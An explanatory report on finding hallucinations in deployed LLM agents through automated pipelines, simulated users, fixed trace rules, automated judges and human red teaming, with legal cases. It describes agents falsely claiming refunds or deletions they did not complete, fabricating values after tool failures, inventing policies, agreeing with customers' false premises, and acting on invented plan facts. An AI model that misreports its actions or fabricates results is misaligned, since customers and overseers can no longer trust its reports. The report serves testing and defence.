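# Automated Testing and Human Red Teaming of LLM Agents for Hallucinations

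## What is a hallucination in a deployed agent, and how do people look for it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing. Companies and public bodies now use LLMs to answer customers, patients and citizens, but they rarely use the model alone. A deployed agent is an LLM that serves real users and has instructions, a knowledge base and tools, so it can look up a company's policy or change a booking as well as talk.

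A hallucination is a statement that an LLM agent presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the material the agent had to work from. It is written as fluently as a correct statement. Organisations look for hallucinations mainly through automated quality assurance (QA), in which software runs and scores large numbers of conversations, and red teaming, in which people try to make the agent err. Both work better when the testers know where in the system an error can start.

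### Inside a refund agent

An airline might have an agent that handles refunds. The agent has a knowledge base of 200 help articles and three tools, which look up a booking, issue a refund and send an email. The developers have written a page of instructions that the agent receives before every conversation and the customer never sees. The agent must stay polite, answer policy questions from the help articles and refund only what the fare rules allow.

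A customer writes that she has cancelled her flight to Lisbon and asks when her refund will arrive. Software searches the 200 articles for passages close to her question and copies the best few into the model's input, which engineers call retrieval. The model then writes either a reply or a tool call, a short structured line that other software carries out. If it calls the lookup tool, the booking record is added to its input as text, and the model writes again. The trace is the full record of the conversation, including the retrieved documents, the tool calls and their results.

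A false statement can enter at any of these points. Where the help articles don't cover a question, the model may give a typical airline's policy, based on what its training text contained about airlines in general. The instructions may be out of date, so that customers are told the change fee is €50 after it has gone up to €70. Retrieval may return an article about the wrong fare class, or a passage that ends one sentence before the exception. The agent may announce a refund even though the refund tool timed out or returned "pending approval". The conversation is also part of the input, so later replies can build on the customer's false claims or the agent's own earlier mistakes.

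*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test cases for agents, classifies hallucinated actions by the part of the input they contradict: the task instructions, the interaction history, or what the agent can currently observe, such as a web page or a tool's output. Retrieved help articles would count as observations. For a support agent, it helps to separate articles from tool results, if only because different people usually maintain them.

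### Five kinds of hallucination

A grounding error is a claim that the agent's sources do not support, whether or not it is true. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a simulated workplace, where an agent had to ask a colleague for approval to delete some code repositories. The colleague asked something outside the task, and the agent answered "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in anything it had seen.

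A factual error is a claim that is false about the world, whatever the sources say. It often comes together with a grounding error, but it need not. Suppose that one of the airline's help articles promises refunds within 5 working days. The airline has since changed its payment processor, refunds now take 10, and nobody has updated the article. The customer with the Lisbon booking could get any of these replies:

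| Reply | Does the article support it? | Is it true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your refund will take 5 working days." | Yes | No | Factual error only |
| "Your refund will take 10 working days." | No | Yes | Grounding error only |
| "Your refund will take 24 hours." | No | No | Both |

A tester who compares replies with the help articles will pass the stale "5 working days" and flag the correct "10", while a tester who knows how long refunds really take will do the reverse. The repairs differ too. In the first row, the agent repeated the article accurately, so the article needs editing. In the second, the agent gave the right number without an identifiable source, perhaps based on what other airlines do, and answering this way will produce a wrong number for some other question.

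A true statement still counts as a hallucination if the articles don't support it, because an airline can't run a help desk on guesses and can't tell from the articles alone which guesses are right. Researchers make the same distinction under other names. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates "factuality" from "faithfulness" and puts agent hallucinations under faithfulness, since catching them means checking a claim against its context rather than against general knowledge.

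Agents can also invent the result of a tool, or an action that they never completed. For example, the refund agent writes "I've refunded €212 to your card" when the trace contains no call to the refund tool. Testers can catch this only by checking the trace, not the help articles. In another of the workplace cases that Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent had to message several people about their passwords. It tried to open Mark's chat, but the click failed and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike. In a milder version, which Qiu and colleagues call perception hallucination, the agent misreads, distorts or partly leaves out a genuine tool result.

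Many agents write a plan before they act, and the plan can rely on a made-up fact. For example, a customer with a non-refundable ticket asks for her money back. The agent writes in its plan that "the airline cancelled this flight, so the fare is refundable", although nothing in the trace mentions a cancellation, and then calls the refund tool. The customer may see only a confirmation that the refund went through, which is accurate. A tester who reads only the agent's replies will therefore miss the hallucination.

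The last kind of hallucination begins with a false claim by the user. Suppose a customer writes to an airline's agent, "Since you allow free cancellation within 48 hours, please confirm that I'm covered." The airline has no such rule, but the agent replies, "Yes, you're covered." This still counts as a hallucination, even though the agent only agreed with the customer, because the customer now has confirmation from the airline. Testers treat this kind separately because the agent might well answer a neutral question about the cancellation policy correctly, so the error may stay hidden until someone includes the false premise in the question.

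These kinds overlap. An agent's report of a refund that never happened is also a false claim and an unsupported one. The labels mainly help a tester decide where to look: the help articles, the outside world, the tool results, the plan, or the customer's own message.

Not every mistake an agent makes is a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. Clicking a button that does not exist is a hallucinated action, while going to the wrong page may just be poor planning. If the refund agent emails a customer before issuing the refund, when the procedure requires issuing the refund first, it has made an error without stating anything false.

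### Cases that reached the courts and the press

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within days and did not get the discount. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

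In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page, since both were parts of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for a customer to double-check one part of the site against another.

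Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used. People often cite the case as an LLM hallucination, but the wrong sentence may have come from an old script. A test that compared the answer with the page it linked to would have exposed the error either way.

The Cursor case of April 2025 did involve a generative system. Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users were logged out when they switched between devices. Those who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were expected behaviour under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. Co-founder Michael Truell acknowledged the error on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug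 behind the logouts. By then, users were reportedly cancelling their subscriptions. Air Canada's chatbot had contradicted a correct page, whereas Cursor's bot made up a policy to explain a fault that nobody had yet diagnosed.

A German court examined the question of testing in more detail in May 2026. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, the clinic's chatbot received three plain questions in April 2025 about whether the two were medical specialists and in what field. It gave a different answer each time, calling them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, in aesthetic medicine, and in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not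 exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

Both sides agreed that the texts in the chatbot's database contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications, so the chatbot's false answers were grounding errors as well as factual ones. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could establish whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm nevertheless held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct. It added that even under a more lenient standard, the company would have had to prevent them before launch. The court reasoned that prospective patients would obviously ask about specialist titles, that a careful operator should have expected invented answers, and that the quick fix after the complaint showed how easy prevention would have been. The judges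 left open whether the same holds when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question, and found that the questions in this case were neither slanted nor leading.

CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists that ruling as not final as of June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice open. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the German and Canadian decisions together as a possible move towards strict liability for what a company's chatbot tells customers. This interpretation fits Hamm better than Moffatt, where the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. A record of serious testing might help a defendant under a standard of care, but under strict liability testing helps only by preventing the false statement.

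Later the same month, a Munich court applied similar reasoning to a search engine. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) recounts that the court granted an interim injunction after Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. According to the headnotes of LG München I (2026), such summaries are the operator's own content and not mere search results. PPC Land reports that the court ruled this way partly because the overviews contained claims found in no source, which is a grounding error.

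American law is less settled. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no comparable US decision, although a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In July, Google lost a bid to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The suit can proceed, but the ruling did not decide who is liable.

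### Looking for hallucinations

An automated QA pipeline is software that generates or replays conversations, scores the replies, and reports or blocks failures. The airline's pipeline might run 2,000 conversations whenever somebody edits the agent's instructions, and stop the new version from going live if too many replies fail. Pipelines are well suited to repetitive tests that would bore people, such as asking the Lisbon question in forty wordings every night.

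Red teaming is a bounded exercise in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. In this report, the testers are people unless otherwise stated. The airline might give five people two days to get the agent to promise a refund that the fare rules forbid. A person can follow up on an answer that sounds slightly off. The Aesthetify case was not a formal exercise, but it shows how follow-up questions can help. The first answer alone might have passed for true, but the three questions produced three different titles, which could not all be right.

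The coverage of either kind of testing is the share of a defined set of situations, sources or failure types that it has exercised. If the airline's tests draw on 150 of the 200 help articles, they cover 75% of the articles. But the same tests may cover no tool failures, such as the refund tool timing out. A list of articles also leaves out the questions that no article answers, and the Cursor bot went wrong on a question of that kind. A coverage figure is therefore useful only if readers know what the testers chose to count.

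Testers also have to decide whether a reply has failed. Conventional software tests often compare a program's output, character by character, with one stored answer. This works well for a calculator but not for the refund agent. If the stored answer is "Your refund will take 10 working days", the test rejects "Expect the money in about two weeks", which is a good reply. Checking only for the phrase "10 working days" would accept "Your refund will take 10 working days, and we'll add a €50 voucher", even if the agent made up the voucher.

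Aesthetify's fix had a form of this problem. The company told its chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that suppressed the word in replies. That dealt with the sentences in the lawsuit. But the clinic had also advertised other doctors who did hold specialist titles, and the filter would suppress true answers about them. It could also miss a false claim of expertise that used different words.

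Zhang and colleagues also note that hallucinations vary from run to run and are hard to reproduce, because each choice an agent makes changes what it sees next. By the fourth message, the customer may be replying to something the agent didn't write in an earlier run, so the fourth answer stored from that run is no longer a useful comparison.

The bigger problem with exact comparison is that the same string can be true in one conversation and a hallucination in the next. "I've refunded €212 to your card" is true only if the refund tool ran and returned success. Exact comparison is still useful for the structured parts of a trace, where a script can check that the refund tool ran once, for €212, on the right booking. For the prose, a person or an automated judge has to compare each statement with the evidence behind it. An automated judge is a language model or classifier that labels a reply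 as hallucinated or not.

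## How does an automated pipeline test an agent before release?

Software or people write the test cases, and the agent answers each one as if a customer had written in. The pipeline stores the trace and applies fixed rules to it. An automated judge assesses whatever the rules can't settle. Whether the release goes ahead depends on the verdicts.

### One test, from help article to verdict

Suppose the airline has corrected its refund article, which now gives 10 working days. Refunds above €200 also need staff approval, and for those the 10 days start when the refund is approved.

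A language model reads the article and invents customers who would need it. One has cancelled a €212 flight to Lisbon and wants a refund. Her test case consists of a made-up booking in a copy of the airline's database, instructions for whoever plays her, a refund tool that returns "pending approval", and the facts a correct reply must contain. Someone at the airline checks those facts, because an error in them would make good replies fail every time the test runs.

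Tests drawn only from help articles miss questions like the one Cursor's bot answered wrongly. Past support tickets fill some of the gap because they contain customers' actual questions and wording. Known failures, such as a conversation in which the agent invented a voucher, go into the regression suite, a fixed set of tests that the pipeline reruns after every change to the agent.

The simplest way to run a test case is with a script that sends the same messages in the same order every time. This works for a single question, but a script can't adapt to the agent's replies. If the agent asks for a booking number, for example, the script might send its next question about baggage instead of providing the number. For longer conversations, the pipeline therefore uses a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer and responds to what the agent writes.

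In this run the agent looks up the booking, calls the refund tool and gets "pending approval" back. It then writes: "I've refunded €212 to your card. The money will arrive within 10 working days, and you can rebook within 30 days without a change fee."

The fixed rules run first. One checks that the refund tool returned success whenever a reply claims a refund. The tool didn't return success here, so the conversation has already failed. Another rule compares amounts of money with the booking record, and €212 passes. The rest goes to the judge with the refund article. The judge should find that nothing supports the free rebooking and that the 10 days haven't started yet.

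The airline still has to choose what blocks a release, because the method doesn't set a threshold. It might block any version that falsely reports making a refund, and tolerate other hallucinations in up to 1% of conversations, or 20 out of 2,000. Because hallucinations vary from run to run, careful testers also run each case several times.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated user with people and compared the results. Both used τ-bench, a public set of 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, in which the agent has a database, tools and a policy to follow.

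Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, solved 63.6% of the tasks with people. It solved more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. They tended to give a name, an email address and an order number in the first message, while a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. People also showed anger more openly, for example when the agent wouldn't waive a fee.

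Better instructions may not be enough to make a simulator behave like a person. Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a prompt for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits moved closer to those of people, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users did no better. Agents succeeded less often with these models than with people, apparently because the models followed the task instructions poorly.

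The second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that an agent's success rate with simulated users can be higher or lower than its rate with people. The researchers sorted 18 of the shop tasks by how often GPT-4o solved them with a simulated user. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded 39% of the time with American participants. On tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time. Part of that second difference is probably a selection effect, since five failures in a row are often partly due to chance. The agent's score also depended on which model played the customer. Over all 115 shop tasks, it scored 67% with one model and 76% with another.

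An average success rate can also hide differences between groups of users. The agent succeeded on 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results predicted its performance less accurately for the second group.

Neither study counted hallucinations. The nearest measure is Seshadri and colleagues' "output errors", which are agent replies that omit required information or get it wrong. These occurred in 31% of simulated conversations and in 12% to 24% of conversations with people, depending on the group. So simulated users do not always make an agent look more truthful than it is. Still, guessing can lead to hallucinations, and a customer who supplies every detail at once leaves the agent little to guess.

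The participants were paid to play a role, and real customers with real money at stake may also behave differently from them. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to check whether the conclusions hold.

### What a fixed rule can settle

A script can easily check the structured parts of a trace. Finding the claim to check is harder, because the agent can word it in many ways.

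| Statement by the agent | What can check it |
|---|---|
| "I've refunded €212 to your card." | A rule: the refund tool must have returned success for €212 |
| "Your flight leaves at 14:35." | A rule: the time must match the booking record |
| "You can rebook within 30 days without a change fee." | A judge, with the help articles |
| "Yes, you're covered." | A judge, with the help articles and the customer's question |

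*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives a rule for the plainest case of fabrication. A trace counts as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its final answer asserts an action or result that only a tool could have produced. An agent that says "I've refunded you" without any tool output would therefore fail. Refusals, empty answers and statements of intent, such as "I'll refund you now", don't count as fabrication.

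That rule would miss the Lisbon conversation, where the agent called the tool and then misreported the result. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. To catch such errors, a rule has to check what the tools returned or, better still, the mailbox itself.

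τ-bench tests an agent by checking the final state of the system. After each conversation, a script compares the database with the one correct outcome and searches the agent's replies for required pieces of text. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, to look for conversations in which the agent announced a success that the database didn't show. In one example, an agent said it had processed a $686 refund, but there was no record of it. Of 1,797 airline conversations by agents from eight model families, 393 failed. In 45% of those failures, or about a tenth of all the airline conversations, the agent claimed to have done the job.

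To find claims of success, Advani searched the last message of each failed conversation for phrases such as "successfully", "all set" or "refunded" followed by an amount, and for admissions such as "I cannot". These patterns agreed with human labels 91.5% of the time on a sample of 200. But the sample left out ambiguous messages, which matched both lists or neither. Such messages made up a fifth of all failures, and a pipeline would have to pass them to a judge.

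Relying on a judge model alone works badly for this kind of hallucination, although it would be simpler. Advani tested how well five judge models could tell false successes from real ones. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

A customer has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues report that people judged 71% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. The researchers see this as a weakness of the check, which is strict and can reject an acceptable solution. Some of the disagreement may also come from people believing an agent that told them everything was done.

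In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) settled by trial and error on applying rules before a language model judge. Their monitor checks an agent's final answer while the agent is running. An early version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

The replacement first uses code to extract the main values from the answer, and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output. A separate check recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows that the agent retrieved, because a correct total may not appear in the raw data. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor prompts the agent to restate it. A language model then reviews the remaining answers, but only to judge whether the agent answered a different question from the one it received.

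This, together with supervision of the agent's earlier steps, cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs in which a tool was set to fail. The rate probably didn't fall further partly because code can only compare an answer with what the tools returned. In one run, a tool returned half of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. A check that added up the retrieved rows would also get $32,000.

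### Parloa's version

Parloa, which builds conversational agents for customer service, described its testing process in June 2026. *Red teaming conversational AI agents* (Deutsch, 2026) calls the whole process red teaming, although software plays the customer in most of the conversations and scores them.

The tests come from a catalogue of scenarios. Each scenario has a briefing, which describes the customer and their strategy, and a table of details such as wording and account status. The simulator plays the briefing once for every row. A typical project uses 30 to 40 scenarios and produces 1,000 to 1,500 conversations or more, or roughly 25 to 50 per scenario. That is enough to find common failures, but a failure that occurs in 1% of a scenario's conversations will probably be missed.

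Parloa also arranges the scenarios in a grid. For a payment agent, the grid might combine different ways for callers to prove their identity with different account states and requested actions. When a conversation fails, its position on the grid helps show which step went wrong.

Hallucinations fall under one of five risk categories; the others are safety, security, bias and harm to the brand. In some hallucination tests, the simulated customer misstates a balance, insists that an agent confirmed something yesterday, or asks, "Your company has a 90-day grace period, right?" In others, a tool returns an error, an empty result or "no match", and the test checks that the agent doesn't make up the missing information.

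Parloa logs every conversation in full, including the tool calls. Fixed rules take precedence in the scoring. Deutsch writes that "anything that can be expressed as a rule should be a rule". A separate language model judges the rest and gives each conversation a pass or fail with an explanation. Parloa's staff review the judge's mistakes during the project and adjust its instructions.

The rules that Deutsch lists mostly cover security and procedure. They catch an agent that opens account data before checking the caller's identity or reads out a full card number. None of them compares a claimed action with the trace. The judge assesses factual accuracy, using the transcript and a set of criteria. If the transcript leaves out the tool results, the judge can't verify whether a refund went through.

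Finally, an expert tests the agent manually by talking to it, concentrating on the weak points that the automated runs found and on approaches that a script wouldn't cover. Any new kind of failure becomes a scenario in the catalogue. After the client has made its fixes, Parloa reruns the same conversations to see whether the fixes worked or broke anything else. The catalogue then serves as the regression suite for later changes.

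The client receives a report that recommends approval, approval with conditions or no approval. Parloa ranks hallucinations as medium severity, below leaked personal data and successful attacks on the agent's instructions. That ranking looks too low for some cases. Parloa also ranks contradicting the knowledge base as medium, and Air Canada lost its tribunal case over a very similar error.

This description comes from Parloa, which sells these agents. The company publishes no failure rates, so an outsider can't tell how many conversations fail, how often the judge is wrong or how much the manual session adds.

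### Breaking a tool on purpose

Tools rarely fail in ordinary test conversations, so some tests make them fail. The tester wants to see whether the agent admits it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simple test in which the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a separate test on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for example by reporting actions it hadn't completed.

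Both tests ran without the standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its own products to prevent such behaviour, so the results describe the model alone. An airline that builds on GPT-6 Astra adds its own instructions and tools, and would have to repeat the tests on the finished agent.

The system card describes the search test in only three sentences. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card offered "barely any details about the evaluation" for its internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

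In a broken-tool test, the agent can't complete the task, so it shouldn't lose marks for failing. In one *DecepEval* (2026) test, an agent must revoke a login credential and confirm that the revocation worked, but the tool can't reach the system. The judge is told to look for a false claim of completion in the agent's report, and not to count the failed tool call itself as deception.

How the tool fails makes a large difference to how honestly the agent replies. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 questions that each asked for one exact value, such as an account balance, and rigged the tool so that it never returned a usable one. The paper counted two kinds of dishonest reply. Either the agent gave a value anyway, or it gave a false excuse, such as "I am not able to access account balances", when the tool was meant for looking them up.

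The main analysis covered 688 of the questions and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. When the tool reported an error or a timeout, none of the replies were dishonest under the main set of instructions. When it reported "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of replies were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% when the value was corrupted and 3.5% when the result broke off before the value.

Kaynar and colleagues found much the same pattern in longer tasks, where agents worked with files, databases and web services. They tested four models with nine types of fault in 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. Partial results that looked complete caused fabrication most often, in 38.3% of the runs with that fault. In most cases the agent never repeated the request, because nothing suggested a problem.

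The two studies had different results for obvious failures. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents still fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs where the system denied them permission. Longer tasks may explain the difference, because they give an agent more material for a plausible answer. In both studies, the agents did worst when the tool appeared to have worked. The airline should test both kinds of failure, because a missing search tool is fairly obvious, and a good result on OpenAI's test is weak evidence of how an agent will handle half a booking record marked "ok".

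Sethi and colleagues also found a simple way to let a rule handle this problem. They added a sentence to the instructions requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The status line was accurate in more than 99% of cases, so a script can read it and stop or reroute the conversation. The result comes from single lookups, so it would be worth checking on longer conversations before relying on it.

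### Freezing the agent at a risky step

If a hallucination depends on the eighth message, a test that runs the whole conversation has to generate the first seven every time, and they may come out differently. A snapshot test avoids this by saving the agent's whole input just before the risky step and generating only the next reply or action. The airline could save the Lisbon conversation right after the refund tool returns "pending approval", then generate the next message 50 times.

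*MIRAGE-Bench*, whose categories of hallucinated action were described earlier, is a collection of such snapshots. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on tasks from existing benchmarks and selected by hand the steps where a hallucination was likely and the input contained enough information to avoid it. They then used a language model to create more cases by changing details. For instance, if a simulated colleague had asked the agent a question it couldn't answer, the model substituted other questions the agent couldn't answer.

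The snapshots cover six kinds of risky situation:

- a question outside the agent's task
- an action that didn't have the expected effect
- a goal that can't be reached
- unclear or misleading instructions
- a history that contains repeated or failed actions
- a pop-up that gets in the way

A judge model, o4-mini, labelled each response as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. A response is "incomplete" if the agent keeps looking for a missing button without inventing one or reporting that it's missing.

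The models hallucinated in 26% to 44% of the snapshots overall, with GPT-4o at 34% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 29%. Most models hallucinated most often when the goal was unreachable, at rates of up to 65%, while pop-ups caused almost no hallucinations. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current agents. They also don't show how often agents hallucinate in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose the moments at which agents tend to go wrong.

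The judge matched human labels on 76% of 160 responses, and it recognised 79% of the responses that people had labelled as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 90%. Because the judge misses about a fifth of the hallucinations, small differences between models don't mean much.

Snapshots suit regression suites because every version of the agent faces the same situation. However, they can't show what happens next, such as whether the agent corrects itself when the customer objects. They can also become outdated, because the saved messages come from an earlier version of the agent and a new version might never have got into that situation.

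### What teams test in practice

There is little evidence on how many teams do any of this. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count. It examined the public code of 157 open-source agent projects as of May 2026. All of them had at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity.

| Type of test found in the project | Share of projects |
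|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or tests resembling red teaming | 49.7% |
| Tests with hostile inputs, such as hidden instructions | 5.1% |

Conventional tests check the code around the model, for example whether a session saves its settings. They can all pass while the agent tells customers about refunds that never happened. The evaluations in the third row examine what the model chooses to do, but Dai and colleagues found none in half of the projects. The examples given of these evaluations mostly concern the agent's actions, such as whether it picked the right tools. None of the four types is specifically about false statements.

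The study probably misses some testing, since teams may keep their evaluations private. But it also counts any test present in the code, even if nobody runs it or it doesn't work. Most of the projects are coding tools, personal assistants and browser agents. Companies with customer-service agents have more reason to test for false statements, but they seldom publish their code and instead offer evidence like Parloa's account.

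## How does software decide that a statement is hallucinated?

An automated judge handles the statements that fixed rules can't settle. Most judges compare the reply with evidence from the agent's own sources or from the web. Without evidence, a judge can ask the agent the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Small trained detectors are another option, and some of them examine a language model's internal activity instead of its words.

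### Checking a reply against the agent's sources

The customer with the cancelled Lisbon flight asks how to get her money back. The agent replies: "Your fare is refundable, and you'll get €212 back on the card you paid with. Refunds above €200 need staff approval. You have 90 days to request yours." A language model splits the reply into five claims, and the judge looks for evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
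|---|---|---|
| The fare is refundable. | Booking record | Supported |
| The refund is €212. | Booking record | Supported |
| The money goes back to the card she paid with. | Refund article | Supported |
| Refunds above €200 need staff approval. | Refund article | Supported |
| She has 90 days to request the refund. | The refund article allows 30 | Contradicted |

The faithfulness score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, here 4/5 = 0.8. A customer who believes the reply and waits until day 60 will lose the whole €212, even though the score is fairly high.

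This way of scoring goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which compared biographies written by language models with Wikipedia. It scored single facts instead of whole sentences because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. ChatGPT's overall score was 58%.

The score depends on how the software splits the reply into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements: each claim asserts only one thing, the claims together cover the sentence, every person or thing in the sentence appears in at least one claim, and no claim repeats another. Repeats distort the score. If the claim about the refundable fare appeared twice in the list above, the reply would get 5/6, or 0.83, even though the deadline would still be wrong. The method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026)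 also preserves negations, quantities and dates, since losing a "not" reverses a claim. It hides the source documents from the model splitting the reply, so they can't influence how the model words the claims.

Language models now split text into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked by hand 410 claims extracted from 15 replies. One claim misstated the reply, 13 were hard to interpret without the surrounding text, and three claims in the replies had not been extracted.

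The judge then tests each claim for entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. "Refunds arrive within 10 working days of approval" entails "Refunds arrive within three weeks of approval" if there are no public holidays. It doesn't entail "Refunds arrive within 10 working days of your request". The judge can be a large language model with suitable instructions, or a small classifier trained on pairs of sentences to output "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

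Long sources need more than one reading, because a rule and its exception may be far apart. The *Retromorphic Testing* method first compares each claim with the sources chunk by chunk, then checks it again against the full text, using the first verdict only as a hint. The method flags the whole reply if any claim is unfaithful, so the Lisbon reply would fail.

Measuring how similar the reply is to the source would take less computation, but it can miss factual errors. Software can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the distance between them. "You have 30 days" and "You have 90 days" are very similar texts, even though they give different deadlines. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), similarity checks separated sound answers from hallucinations perfectly on one test set. On another, which contained hallucinations by ChatGPT, they flagged every sound answer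 as well. In that second set, 87% of the hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences from the source.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates claims that the sources contradict, such as the 90-day deadline, from claims that they don't support, such as a voucher that no article mentions. The method searches separately for supporting and contradicting passages, and it can decline to give a verdict. This is useful at an airline where one article gives 10 working days and a forgotten one still gives 5. Min and colleagues had assumed that the sources don't conflict.

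They had also assumed that every claim matters equally, which is why the Lisbon reply scores 0.8. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much this assumption hides important errors and omissions. They had a language model answer 6,733 questions, then produce one version of each answer with the most important fact falsified and another with that fact removed. For questions with a single answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system, falsifying the key fact lowered the average score only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Removing it left the score almost unchanged, at 82.8%.

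Wanner and colleagues propose a stricter rule, in which a language model labels the vital claims and the reply fails if any of them lacks support. On the single-answer questions, this rule failed 90% of the falsified answers, but it also failed 45% of the normal ones. Some of those probably contained real errors, since a language model wrote them too. Even so, an airline that adopted the rule would probably have many replies to review. The airline could do better by deciding for itself which claims are vital, because its test cases already list the facts a correct reply must contain.

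That list also helps with omissions, which a faithfulness score can't detect. An agent that replies only "Your fare is refundable" scores 1.0 even though it leaves out the deadline. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds a second score for how many facts from a reference list appear in the reply, with more weight on the important ones.

A faithfulness score also does not show whether the agent found the right source. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 113 retrieval system configurations and found no correlation between how well they retrieved relevant documents and how faithful the answers were (r = −0.01).

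### Checking against the world

To catch factual errors such as the stale "5 working days", a judge needs evidence from outside the agent's knowledge base, usually from a web search. It splits the reply into claims as before, searches for each one, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) describes SAFE, a 2024 method that works this way.

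Search works well for checking claims about public facts, such as whether a traveller needs a visa for Portugal. It is less useful for checking how long an airline takes to pay refunds, because the top result may well be the airline's own help article, with the same outdated number in it. Somebody has to check claims like that with the airline's finance department.

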